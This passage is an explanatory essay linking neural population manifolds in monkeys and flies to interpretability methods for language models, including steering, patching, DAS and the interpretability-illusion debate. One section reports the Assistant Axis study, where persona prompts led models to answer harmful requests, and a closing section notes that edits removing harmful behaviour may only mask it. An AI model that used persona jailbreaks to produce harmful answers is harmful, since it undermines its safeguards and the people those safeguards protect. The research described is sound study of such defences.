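| The new rule lay further from the old one | Angles between old and new rules were similar, mostly 40 to 80 degrees |
| Single units had to change their tuning more | The required changes in preferred direction were similar |
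| There were more possibilities to search through | For one monkey, both kinds of change came from the same number of candidates |
| The monkeys were moving their hands | Hand movements were tiny in both cases |

The fourth check required a different design because, for the first monkey, an outside change shuffled 39 units on average, while an inside change shuffled only ten factors. For the second monkey's outside changes, the researchers divided the most active units into ten groups and shuffled whole groups, so both kinds of change had 3,628,800 possible shuffles. The difference in learning between inside and outside changes remained.

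The third check bears on whether populations or single neurons are the better level of description. Within each kind of change, how much individual units had to alter their tuning did not predict how much the monkey learned, so studying the units one by one could not have shown which rules would be easy.

Sadtler and colleagues chose to use ten factors. Estimates of the best number ranged from 4 to 16 between days, but ten did nearly as well as the best number on 78 of 88 days. They make no claim about the true dimension of motor cortex, and expect that a richer task would reveal more dimensions. They suggest that undetected dimensions are why monkeys learned a few of the outside changes easily. This explanation came after the results, but missing some dimensions would have blurred the contrast between the two groups of sessions, so it can't have created that contrast.

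### The same patterns for different movements

An animal can learn in many ways while staying within the manifold. The same group later analysed 48 sessions with inside changes, from the two original monkeys and a third, to see which of these ways the monkeys used.

The toy recording of neurons A and B shows the options. Suppose the cursor's velocity is the value along the leading component, the sum of the two neurons' activity. Time bins 4 and 5 then push the cursor right at a speed of 2.8, and bins 1 and 2 push it left. Now the experimenter makes the cursor follow the other component, the difference between A and B, with values of −1.4, 1.4, 0, −1.4 and 1.4 in the five bins. A monkey that wants to go right could do any of the following:

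| Strategy | Spikes from A and B when aiming right | Speed to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 11 and 9, or 13 and 7 | −1.4 or 1.4, averaging zero |
| Keep only the old "right" pattern that still works | 13 and 7 | 1.4 |
| Also borrow a pattern once used for "left" | 13 and 7, or 9 and 3 | 1.4 |
| Produce the best pattern, even if it is new | 12 and 4 | 2.8 |

The researchers called borrowing "reassociation" and producing the best new patterns "realignment". They also considered "rescaling", in which the animal varies its activity more along components that the change has weakened and less along those it has strengthened. For each strategy, they calculated the activity that would give the best performance within realistic limits on firing rates and variability.

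The monkeys' activity matched reassociation. After learning, their activity patterns were about as close to the earlier patterns as reassociation predicted (P = 0.55 for the difference), while realignment and rescaling predicted many patterns that never appeared (P < 10⁻¹⁰). Reassociation also predicted how quickly they would reach the targets. The monkeys' performance did not fully recover, just as the borrowed patterns in the example reach only half the original speed.

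A mild form of realignment, moving the activity for each direction just 15% of the way towards the best patterns, could have produced the same performance. But the activity for each direction changed far more than that, mostly because the monkeys began using patterns previously associated with other directions. Small differences between sessions suggested some realignment alongside this reassociation.

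The monkeys had good reason to find new patterns, since they were still slower than before and faster control meant quicker rewards. But over one to two hours, they seem to have been limited to an even smaller set of patterns than the ten-dimensional manifold allows.

### Running activity backwards

A set of patterns doesn't specify the order in which they occur. In 2025 Emily Oby, Alan Degenhart and colleagues published an experiment on whether monkeys can change the normal order of activity in their motor cortex. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025), the monkeys saw their own neural activity as a moving cursor. The researchers asked them to move the cursor along the natural sequence, and also backwards or sideways relative to it. Pecchia reports in *The one-way paths of neural population activity* that the monkeys couldn't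 reverse the sequence, although they could see what was required and would have received a reward. Byron Yu, one of the senior researchers, describes the sequences as obligatory over one to two hours.

Reversal is a stricter test than a new cursor rule because the monkey has just produced every pattern on the reversed path. A limit on which patterns are possible therefore can't explain the failure.

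A limit on how activity changes could explain it. Suppose activity follows d**r**/dt = f(**r**) + **u**, the equation behind the pendulum account of motor cortex. Without input, activity at the point **r** moves with velocity f(**r**). To make it move backwards at the same speed, the input has to satisfy

f(**r**) + **u** = −f(**r**), so **u** = −2f(**r**)

To reverse a sequence of neural activity, the input must be twice as strong as the natural flow, because it has to cancel that flow and supply an equal one in the opposite direction. Holding activity still takes input equal to the natural flow, and turning it sideways at the same speed takes √2, or about 1.4, times the natural flow. If the input to motor cortex can't be strong enough to reverse the sequence, or can't point in the direction needed, the sequence will run only one way.

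If motor cortex only copied its input, reversing the input would reverse the activity. The monkeys' failure to reverse the activity is evidence against that account only if their brains can reverse the input. If the input came from another area with its own fixed sequence, a motor cortex that only copied it would fail the test too. The experiment shows that the sequence is hard to change, which a plot of rotations can't show, but it doesn't show that the cause is in motor cortex.

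In *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, a commentary on the result, Orsborn (2025) concludes that the time course of activity can't change rapidly, so it may both reflect and constrain how the brain computes.

### More time, and a different place to learn

Practice loosens the limits on which activity patterns are possible. Sadtler and colleagues suspected that learning outside changes relies on the slow processes by which people acquire skills, and that several days of training might expand or rotate the manifold. Bayones and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Oby and others in which new activity patterns emerged with longer learning. So the manifold describes what the animal can currently do, and a musician's or an athlete's practice may partly change it.

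It is less clear why this constraint holds for a few hours. Sadtler and colleagues presumed that it reflects connections among the recorded neurons and their neighbours. Gurnani, Liu and Brunton (2026), in *Feedback control of recurrent circuits imposes dynamical constraints on learning*, point instead to the signals that enter motor cortex.

The researchers trained artificial recurrent networks to move a cursor to eight targets using feedback about its position. The networks' activity rotated during movement, and seven or eight principal components captured most of it. The researchers then changed the cursor rule, either inside or outside these components, and retrained either the weights on the networks' inputs or the connections between their units.

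| Result in the simulated networks | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Median recovery of the success rate when only inputs could change | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Recovery when internal connections could change | nearly complete | nearly complete |
| Share of the new rule that inputs could easily influence, relative to the original kind of rule | 0.71 | 0.29 |

Retraining the networks' input weights reproduced the monkeys' difficulty and left the overall pattern of activity nearly unchanged. Retraining the internal connections removed the difficulty and reorganised the activity, neither of which happened in the monkeys. The number of adjustable weights alone does not explain the extra learning, because networks with about 800 adjustable internal weights still learned both kinds of rule equally well, while retraining about 700 input weights did not remove the difficulty.

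The third row concerns controllability, meaning how easily inputs can push activity in a given direction. If an input moves activity ten times as far along one direction as along another, the second direction needs ten times the input for the same effect. This constraint is easy to confuse with one set by the components PCA finds, because activity also tends to vary most in the directions that inputs reach easily. Gurnani and colleagues separated the two by varying how feedback entered the network, and their results suggest that learning depends on controllability.

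Controllability also helps explain why the monkeys learned some inside changes much more easily than others, although all lay in the same manifold. In the simulations, a model based on controllability and changes in the feedback-driven flow accounted for 52% of the variation in learning speed, compared with 19 to 26% for models based on variance and angles.

These results come from simulated networks and depend on the choice of learning rule. Gurnani and colleagues mention earlier simulations in which networks learned through their internal connections and outside changes were still harder to learn, for instance because the error signal that guided learning was imperfect. An experimenter could distinguish the two accounts by recording from the areas that send signals to motor cortex. If fast learning depends on inputs, activity in those areas should change as the monkey masters a new rule.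 *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands* provides some evidence that it does. The monkeys in that experiment planned their movements during a delay, before they had any feedback from the cursor.

### Moving activity around a fly's compass

In all these experiments, the researchers changed what the neurons controlled without manipulating the neurons themselves. A more direct test is to push the neurons into a new pattern of activity and see how the circuit responds. This is the closest neuroscience comes to steering a language model.

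*A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* (Langdon, Genkin and Engel, 2023) reviews the clearest case, the fruit fly's sense of direction. Neurons that track the fly's heading form a circle in a structure near the middle of its brain. Only a small group of neighbouring neurons is active at any moment, and this bump of activity moves round the circle as the fly turns. In activity space, the possible positions of the bump form a ring.

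Experimenters used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, to create a second bump elsewhere on the circle. A state with two bumps doesn't lie on the ring, and the circuit didn't stay in it. The original bump disappeared, leaving only the one at the position the experimenters had chosen. The ring thus describes where activity goes after a disturbance as well as where it is during normal behaviour.

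A model from the 1990s explains this with two kinds of connection. Neighbouring neurons excite each other, which keeps a bump going, and all neurons inhibit each other, so only one bump remains. Other cells connect to the circle with a slight offset and push the bump left or right when the fly turns. Researchers have since traced the fly's wiring with an electron microscope and found these cells and their offset connections.

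Such stimulation is easy to interpret because neurons in the fly's brain are laid out in the same order as their positions on the ring, so shining light on one place produces a pattern the circuit could have produced by itself. Mice also have a ring for head direction, but its neurons are scattered. Shining light on a patch of mouse brain would activate cells from all around the ring, so an experimenter would have to select cells individually to move activity along it.

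### Does a manifold cause anything?

Juan Gallego, who led much of the work on matching activity across days and animals, takes the strongest position in favour of manifolds. In a short talk, *The Manifold Manifesto*, he suggested that they are as real as chairs and tables, have causal power and may be a target of evolution. He had been asked to be provocative, according to the podcast Brain Inspired. He makes a more measured case in the abstract of a talk in Stanford University's *The meaning and perils of neural manifolds* (2026), arguing that manifolds matter to the animal as well as the scientist because they shape behaviour over several timescales.

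Langdon and colleagues, by contrast, hold that a manifold with no link to causal mechanisms is only a description and can't be used to make testable predictions. Different circuits can produce nearly the same ring-shaped manifold, some through excitation between neighbouring neurons and others through patterned inhibition. Two artificial networks trained on the same task can also have similar components but quite different connections.

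Incomplete recordings make this worse. In one set of simulations, researchers sampled 5% of the neurons in two networks. One was a line attractor, which can store a quantity by holding its activity at any point along a line. The other was a chain that passed activity from each stage to the next. The models fitted to the two samples reproduced the recorded activity very well, but both models looked like approximate line attractors.

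Manifolds can generate predictions. Sadtler and colleagues predicted which cursor rules monkeys would learn without knowing how the recorded neurons were wired. Their rule of thumb about populations worked better than anything they could derive from single units. Langdon and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that manifolds don't explain behavior, because the same experiments don't show whether the limit on learning comes from connections within motor cortex or from its inputs.

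The experiments do not establish whether the manifold itself affects learning. Sadtler and colleagues varied whether each new rule fell inside or outside the manifold, and found that this affected learning. They did not change the manifold while keeping everything else fixed, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since changing the possible patterns of activity means changing connections, inputs or cells. The same connections and inputs could produce the manifold and also make some rules hard to learn. Someone who says that the manifold limits learning may then be using shorthand for those causes, much as an engineer can say that a car's turning circle keeps it from entering a driveway, when the steering linkage and the wheelbase determine how tightly it can turn.

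The compact description is still useful, because it can be right when the details are unknown or differ between animals. It is less useful for choosing an intervention. A doctor helping a stroke patient relearn a movement would need to know whether to train the patient's use of feedback or to promote new connections in motor cortex, and the manifold alone isn't enough to decide.

Some researchers are now looking for the missing links between manifolds and particular cells. In the interview *Liset de la Prida explains how neuron subtypes may control the activity* (Middlebrooks, 2026), de la Prida discusses evidence that specific types of neuron control how manifolds form and function. Nobody has mapped the wiring of grid cells, but Langdon and colleagues point to two practical experiments, cooling the cortex to slow its neurons and using drugs to weaken the inhibition between them. Rival circuit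 models that produce the same torus predict different changes in how pairs of grid cells fire relative to each other, so recordings from a few cells could be enough to tell the models apart.

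## Does changing a feature show that the model uses it?

AI researchers can set a model's activations to any values and observe the output, whereas neuroscientists can rarely put a population of neurons into a chosen pattern. But changing a feature can affect the model's behaviour through a route that is inactive when the model runs normally, so the effect doesn't prove that the model uses the feature, though AI researchers often treat it as proof.

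### Steering, removal and patching

Let **h** be a model's activation at some layer and **v** a direction of length one. Researchers mainly use three interventions:

steering: **h** + α**v**

removal: **h** − (**v**·**h**)**v**

patching: **h** + (**v**·**h**′ − **v**·**h**)**v**

Steering adds a chosen amount α of the direction to the activation. Removal, also called ablation, sets the value along the direction to zero. Patching replaces that value with the one from **h**′, the same model's activation for another input. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The Colosseum is in" with one value taken from its run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and see whether it outputs "Paris".

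If these interventions worked cleanly, steering would show that increasing the feature is enough to produce a behaviour, and removal would show that the behaviour depends on the feature. Patching would show that the value along **v** carries the information that distinguishes the two inputs.

Removing a feature can easily leave a model's behavior unchanged even when the model uses that feature. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever either of two signals is present, and harmful requests produce both. If only one signal is removed, the model still refuses harmful requests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and cites cases in which other parts of a network compensated for a removed part.

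Steering and patching can wrongly suggest that a model uses a feature, because they can change behaviour through something the model doesn't normally use. Even good scores on a standard editing test are weak evidence, since Korznikov and colleagues obtained them with partly random dictionaries.

### Holding a model to its usual character

One of the best recent cases starts from a principal component. Chat models normally answer as a helpful assistant but can play other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under each of five descriptions of a role, giving 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged whether each answer took on the role fully or only partly. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations from full and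 partial role-play separately, then applied PCA to the 377 to 463 average vectors from each model.

The leading component had roles like consultant and reviewer at one end and fantastical characters at the other. The roles' positions along it were similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92. The average activation for the default assistant was near one end of this component but closer to the middle of the next nine.

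The design may have contributed to this result. There were only 275 roles, so at least 102 of each model's vectors were a second vector for the same role. Many pairs of vectors therefore differed mainly in whether the model still identified itself as an AI, and PCA could have picked up that contrast.

For most of their experiments, Lu and colleagues used a direction they call the Assistant Axis, which they compute without PCA. It is the average activation for default answers minus the average for answers in which the model fully plays a role. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity to the leading principal component was above 0.71 in all three models.

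They tested the axis on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions came without a persona. Steering towards the assistant end significantly reduced the harmful answers, and the models usually still engaged with the question but gave harmless advice. Steering away from the assistant end made them more likely to claim to have a human life or invent another name, and strong steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical prose.

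Constant steering changes every activation, including those that were already normal. The researchers therefore also tried activation capping, which acts only when the value along the axis falls below a threshold τ:

**h** ← **h** − **v** min(**v**·**h** − τ, 0)

With a threshold of 5, capping raises a value of 2 to 5 and leaves a value of 7 unchanged. The researchers set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the values in their role-playing data and applied capping in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60%.

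### How well controlled was the experiment?

Lu and colleagues found that capping caused no overall loss in other abilities on four benchmarks, which covered instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They tested emotional intelligence because they suspected that holding a model to its assistant character might weaken this ability.

The axis came from role-playing answers, and the harmful prompts came from an existing dataset, so the axis was not fitted to the test. But the researchers chose the layers and threshold by comparing many settings on prompts of this kind and on the same four benchmarks. A fall of 60% over 1,100 prompts is far too large to come from a lucky choice of settings, but the best settings for these attacks may work less well against other attacks.

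The main comparison direction was the leading principal component. Steering along it had similar effects, but capping along it reduced harmful answers less. Because this component is so similar to the direction being tested, the comparison can't show how much an unrelated direction would do. The main experiments don't include random directions of equal size, and Luo and colleagues' work on sycophancy shows how much the choice of random directions can matter. A straightforward addition would be to cap random directions that match the covariance of the activations, each at its own 25th percentile.

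Other results suggest that models use something along this axis in ordinary conversation. In an example with Qwen, the persona prompt lowered the value along the axis, so capping only undid that change. In another experiment, the researchers measured activations without changing them. They created 2,750 opening exchanges with various roles and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The value along the axis during the first answer correlated with the rate of harmful answers that followed, with coefficients of 0.39 to 0.52.

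But the axis doesn't measure harmfulness itself. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that moving away from the assistant makes harmful characters possible but not inevitable.

### A patch that works through an inactive route

The Assistant Axis is a difference between averages. Researchers can instead search for a direction that has the effect they want. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for doing this, called distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher proposes an algorithm that the model might be using, and gradient descent adjusts the direction until patching it changes the model's output as the algorithm predicts.

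Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a search can succeed for the wrong reason. In a simple example, a layer has two numbers. The input sets the left number to −1 or 1, but this number is "disconnected", meaning that nothing later in the model depends on it. The right number is "dormant" because it is always 0, though changing it would change the output by the same amount. The layer therefore contributes nothing to the model's behaviour.

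Now run the model on an input that produces (−1, 0) and patch in values from one that produces (1, 0):

| Direction patched | Activation after the patch | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Left number only, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Right number only, (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal, (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The two activations differ by (2, 0), which has a value of √2 along the diagonal. The patch adds √2 times (0.71, 0.71), or (1, 1), and so moves the right number to a value it never has in normal use. For a direction at angle φ to the horizontal axis, the change in output is

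(2 cos φ) sin φ = sin 2φ

The effect is largest at 45 degrees, so a search that maximizes it finds the diagonal. Patching the opposite diagonal, (0.71, −0.71), changes the output by −1. The two effects cancel when a researcher patches the whole layer.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete sentences such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed the milk to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads detect the position of the repeated name and pass it through the residual stream to other heads, which copy the other name. The 3,072 hidden units of layer 8 contribute little to this process. They feed into only 768 numbers, so their activity has at least 2,304 independent disconnected directions, which have no effect on the output.

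The researchers used DAS to find one direction in these hidden units and another in the residual stream, each meant to carry the position of the repeated name. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how much the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell. A fall of 100% means the two names are equally likely on average.

| What they patched | Fall in the correct name's lead | Answers changed to the wrong name |
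|---|---|---|
| All hidden units of layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the hidden units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that can reach the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The part that can't | 0% | 0% |
| Entire residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the learned direction in the hidden units had a large effect, although patching all of the units slightly helped the model. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers kept only the part of the direction that can affect the output. This would happen if the other part, which is disconnected from the output, had been activating a dormant one. The researchers consider the residual-stream direction faithful to the model's computation, partly because it agrees with what was already known about the attention heads.

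They also connected the effect to methods that edit a fact by changing a model's weights. Such an edit can work by creating a new route through a layer that doesn't store the fact. This would explain why other researchers could edit facts at layers where patching found no sign of them.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for an illusion can reject a direction that everyone accepts. Their example is a small network from Makelov et al.'s paper. An input x sets three hidden units to (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the output equals x.

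Suppose this network runs on 1 and we patch in values from a run on 5. Patching the third unit changes the units' values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), while patching the diagonal of the first two units changes them to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5 in both cases. Makelov and colleagues call the third unit faithful and the diagonal illusory.

Their test removes the part of a direction that can't affect the output and checks whether patching with the rest still works. Wu and colleagues applied it to the third unit. The direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which cancels out in the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with (0, 0.4, 0.2) alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the faithful direction loses 80% of its effect and counts as an illusion.

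The same calculation removes only 60% of the diagonal's effect, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order in this network. Scaling the remaining part to length one before patching doesn't help, because both directions then keep their full effect. The output depends on only one direction of hidden activity, (0, 2, 1), so removing everything else leaves the same direction in both cases. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the hidden units can affect the next stage in up to 768 dimensions. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the labels are artificial in the small network, since rotating its hidden units would swap the roles of the two directions.

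In their reply, Wu and colleagues also argue that changing 4.2% of answers, in a model that does the task correctly 91.6% of the time, looks like a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a fall of about 50% in its lead without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of the model contribute to each answer, so three shifts of the observed size would be enough to change it. Measuring the change in the lead is better for detecting a partial contribution, although it doesn't show that this contribution occurs in normal use.

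The other criticism is about experiments on single pairs of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. A direction trained to turn one answer into the other may work only for that pair. Since the proposed algorithm is essentially "give the other input's answer", we would learn little about how the model recalls facts even if the experiment succeeded.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and say that confirmed cases would be interesting evidence of hidden causal structure. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn what a network could do, but a route that carries no information in ordinary runs doesn't explain how the model picks "Mary".

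### Comparing part of an activation with the whole

In the two-number example, patching the diagonal had an effect but patching the whole activation had none. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, made this comparison into a general check. Let **Δ** be the difference between the two activations and **w** the gradient of the output, meaning how much the output changes for a small change in each number. To a first approximation, patching along **v** changes the output by

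(**v**·**w**)(**v**·**Δ**)

Adding this up over a complete set of perpendicular directions gives **w**·**Δ**, the effect of patching the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other directions move the output back. The largest effect of any single direction is

½(**w**·**Δ** + ‖**w**‖‖**Δ**‖)

and this direction lies halfway between **w** and **Δ**. If **Δ** is (1, 0) and **w** is (1, 1), the whole activation has an effect of 1 and the best direction has an effect of 1.21. If **w** is (0, 1), the whole has no effect and the best direction has an effect of 0.5, which is the illusion again.

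The best direction has ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole activation, where θ is the angle between **w** and **Δ**. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the last activation before the output in tasks with two possible answers, which gives a factor of 3.3. Directions they trained with DAS in fourteen models had median effects 1.6 to 3.0 times that of the whole activation.

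Most of the excess came from the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When the researchers started from the same random directions but trained them to match the effect of the whole activation, their effects differed from that target by a median of 3%.

They also compared learned directions with whole activations at 18,221 places inside six small models, and the learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B classified a film review containing "I cherished it". Swapping the entire activation at the verb in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of swapping the whole review, but swapping only the learned direction had 86%. Swapping the direction had increased the attention from the last word to the verb. When they held attention fixed, the effect fell to 9%.

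An unusually large effect doesn't prove that a direction is illusory, since the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also had a larger effect than the entire residual stream. An effect of normal size doesn't rule out an illusion, because the diagonal in the three-unit network has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. But if patching the whole activation at a site has no effect, a successful patch along one learned direction is poor evidence that the model uses that site.

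On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by the size of their effects, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. A method may therefore rank high because it was optimized to produce large effects.

Differences between averages, like the Assistant Axis, are less prone to this problem. When Tanyel and Ayvaz patched along such differences, the effects were usually close to those of patching the whole activation. They didn't test steering, where the researcher chooses how much of the direction to add.

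### Mappings flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS looks for linear directions. If a model stores information in a more complicated form, researchers could first pass its activations through a flexible, reversible function φ, patch one of the resulting numbers, and convert back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on φ, nearly any network can appear to implement nearly any algorithm for its task.

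The trick works as follows:

1. If every input produces a different activation, φ can identify the input from the activation.
2. φ then relabels each activation as a pair: the value of the algorithm's variable and everything else.
3. The researcher replaces the variable's value with the one from another input.
4. The reverse of φ converts the new pair into some activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires.

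The function carries out the algorithm's steps, and the network only has to be able to produce every answer. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers, and that the network solves the task when no one intervenes on it.

Sutter and colleagues dropped the last assumption in their experiments. They used the same naming task as the GPT-2 studies, with an algorithm whose only variable is the order of the names. With a flexible enough φ, patching produced the algorithm's predicted answer in 100% of cases, even in language models with random weights. The method also worked on small trained models that can't do the task.

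Restricting φ to rotations avoids this result. A rotation turns all activations in the same way, so it can't relabel them one by one. With rotations, patching came close to perfect accuracy only in a fully trained model, and accuracy rose during training much as the model's own performance did.

The restriction assumes that the model stores the variable in a line, plane or higher-dimensional subspace. It still allows for the circle of weekdays, because a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle. But suppose a variable is "yes" when two numbers have the same sign and "no" when their signs differ. The "yes" activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the "no" activations are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No single direction separates the two groups, so a search limited to single directions would miss the variable.

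A researcher who needs a more flexible function can run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights as a control. Rotations also need other checks, because the patching illusion can occur with a single linear direction.

### Activations that never occur naturally

The diagonal patch gave (0, 1), an activation that no input produces. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that many kinds of intervention often take activations outside their natural range. Patching can do this even when every value comes from a real run. For example, if two numbers always rise and fall together, natural activations might be (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Replacing the first number in (−1, −1) with the first number from (1, 1) gives (1, −1), which the model never produces.

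Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures from "pernicious" ones. In this example, the departure is harmless if later layers use only the first number. It is pernicious if they respond to the mismatch between the two numbers in a way that happens to give the expected answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that the two are hard to tell apart in a real network because nobody knows beforehand which interventions succeed for the right reason.

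Even a small change to an activation can give a misleading result. Patching along one direction never moves an activation further than the distance between the two natural activations, yet it can still activate a pathway that is normally dormant. Capping along the Assistant Axis keeps the activation's value on that axis within its usual range, but that value may still form a new combination with the rest of a jailbreak prompt's activation.

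Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with artificial stimulation. An electrical pulse to a nerve in the arm can make the hand close, but this doesn't show what signals the nerve carries when someone picks up a cup. The fruit-fly experiments largely avoided this problem because the light could recreate a natural pattern.

### Predicting what a model will find hard

Some predictions can be tested without editing the activations. Gurnee and colleagues' account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters predicted that inserting "@@" into a line would disrupt the count, and it did. Every activation in that test came from the model's ordinary processing of a text, so the result can't be due to an intervention opening a dormant route.

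In the monkey experiments, researchers also predicted which new tasks would be hard to learn. No published study appears to have done this with a language model, but it would be feasible. A researcher could freeze the model's weights and use a fixed weighted sum of one layer's activations as the "cursor". To move the cursor, training would adjust only a few vectors placed before the prompt. Some cursors would depend on the leading components of the activations and others on directions outside them, with both kinds scaled so that ordinary text moves them equally. If the components reflect limits on what the model can do, training should take longer for the second kind.

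Freezing the weights matters because the difference between the two kinds of task disappeared when Gurnani and colleagues retrained the connections inside their simulated networks. Even with frozen weights, a difference might reflect how easily inputs can drive activity along each direction, so the researcher would need to measure that separately.

A similar test could show whether a model relies on the Assistant Axis to change character. A researcher would train one copy of the model to adopt a new persona while capping the axis, and train other copies while capping random directions with the same variance. If the axis matters, training should be slower when it is capped. The model might also learn the persona despite the cap, which would show that it can change character without moving along the axis.

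Retraining could also test edits meant to remove a harmful behaviour. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that such an edit may suppress the behaviour through a route the model doesn't normally use and leave the usual route intact. If so, brief retraining on unrelated text might bring the behaviour back. If the edit had destroyed the usual route, the model should need about as many examples to relearn the behaviour as a similar model that never had it would need to learn it.
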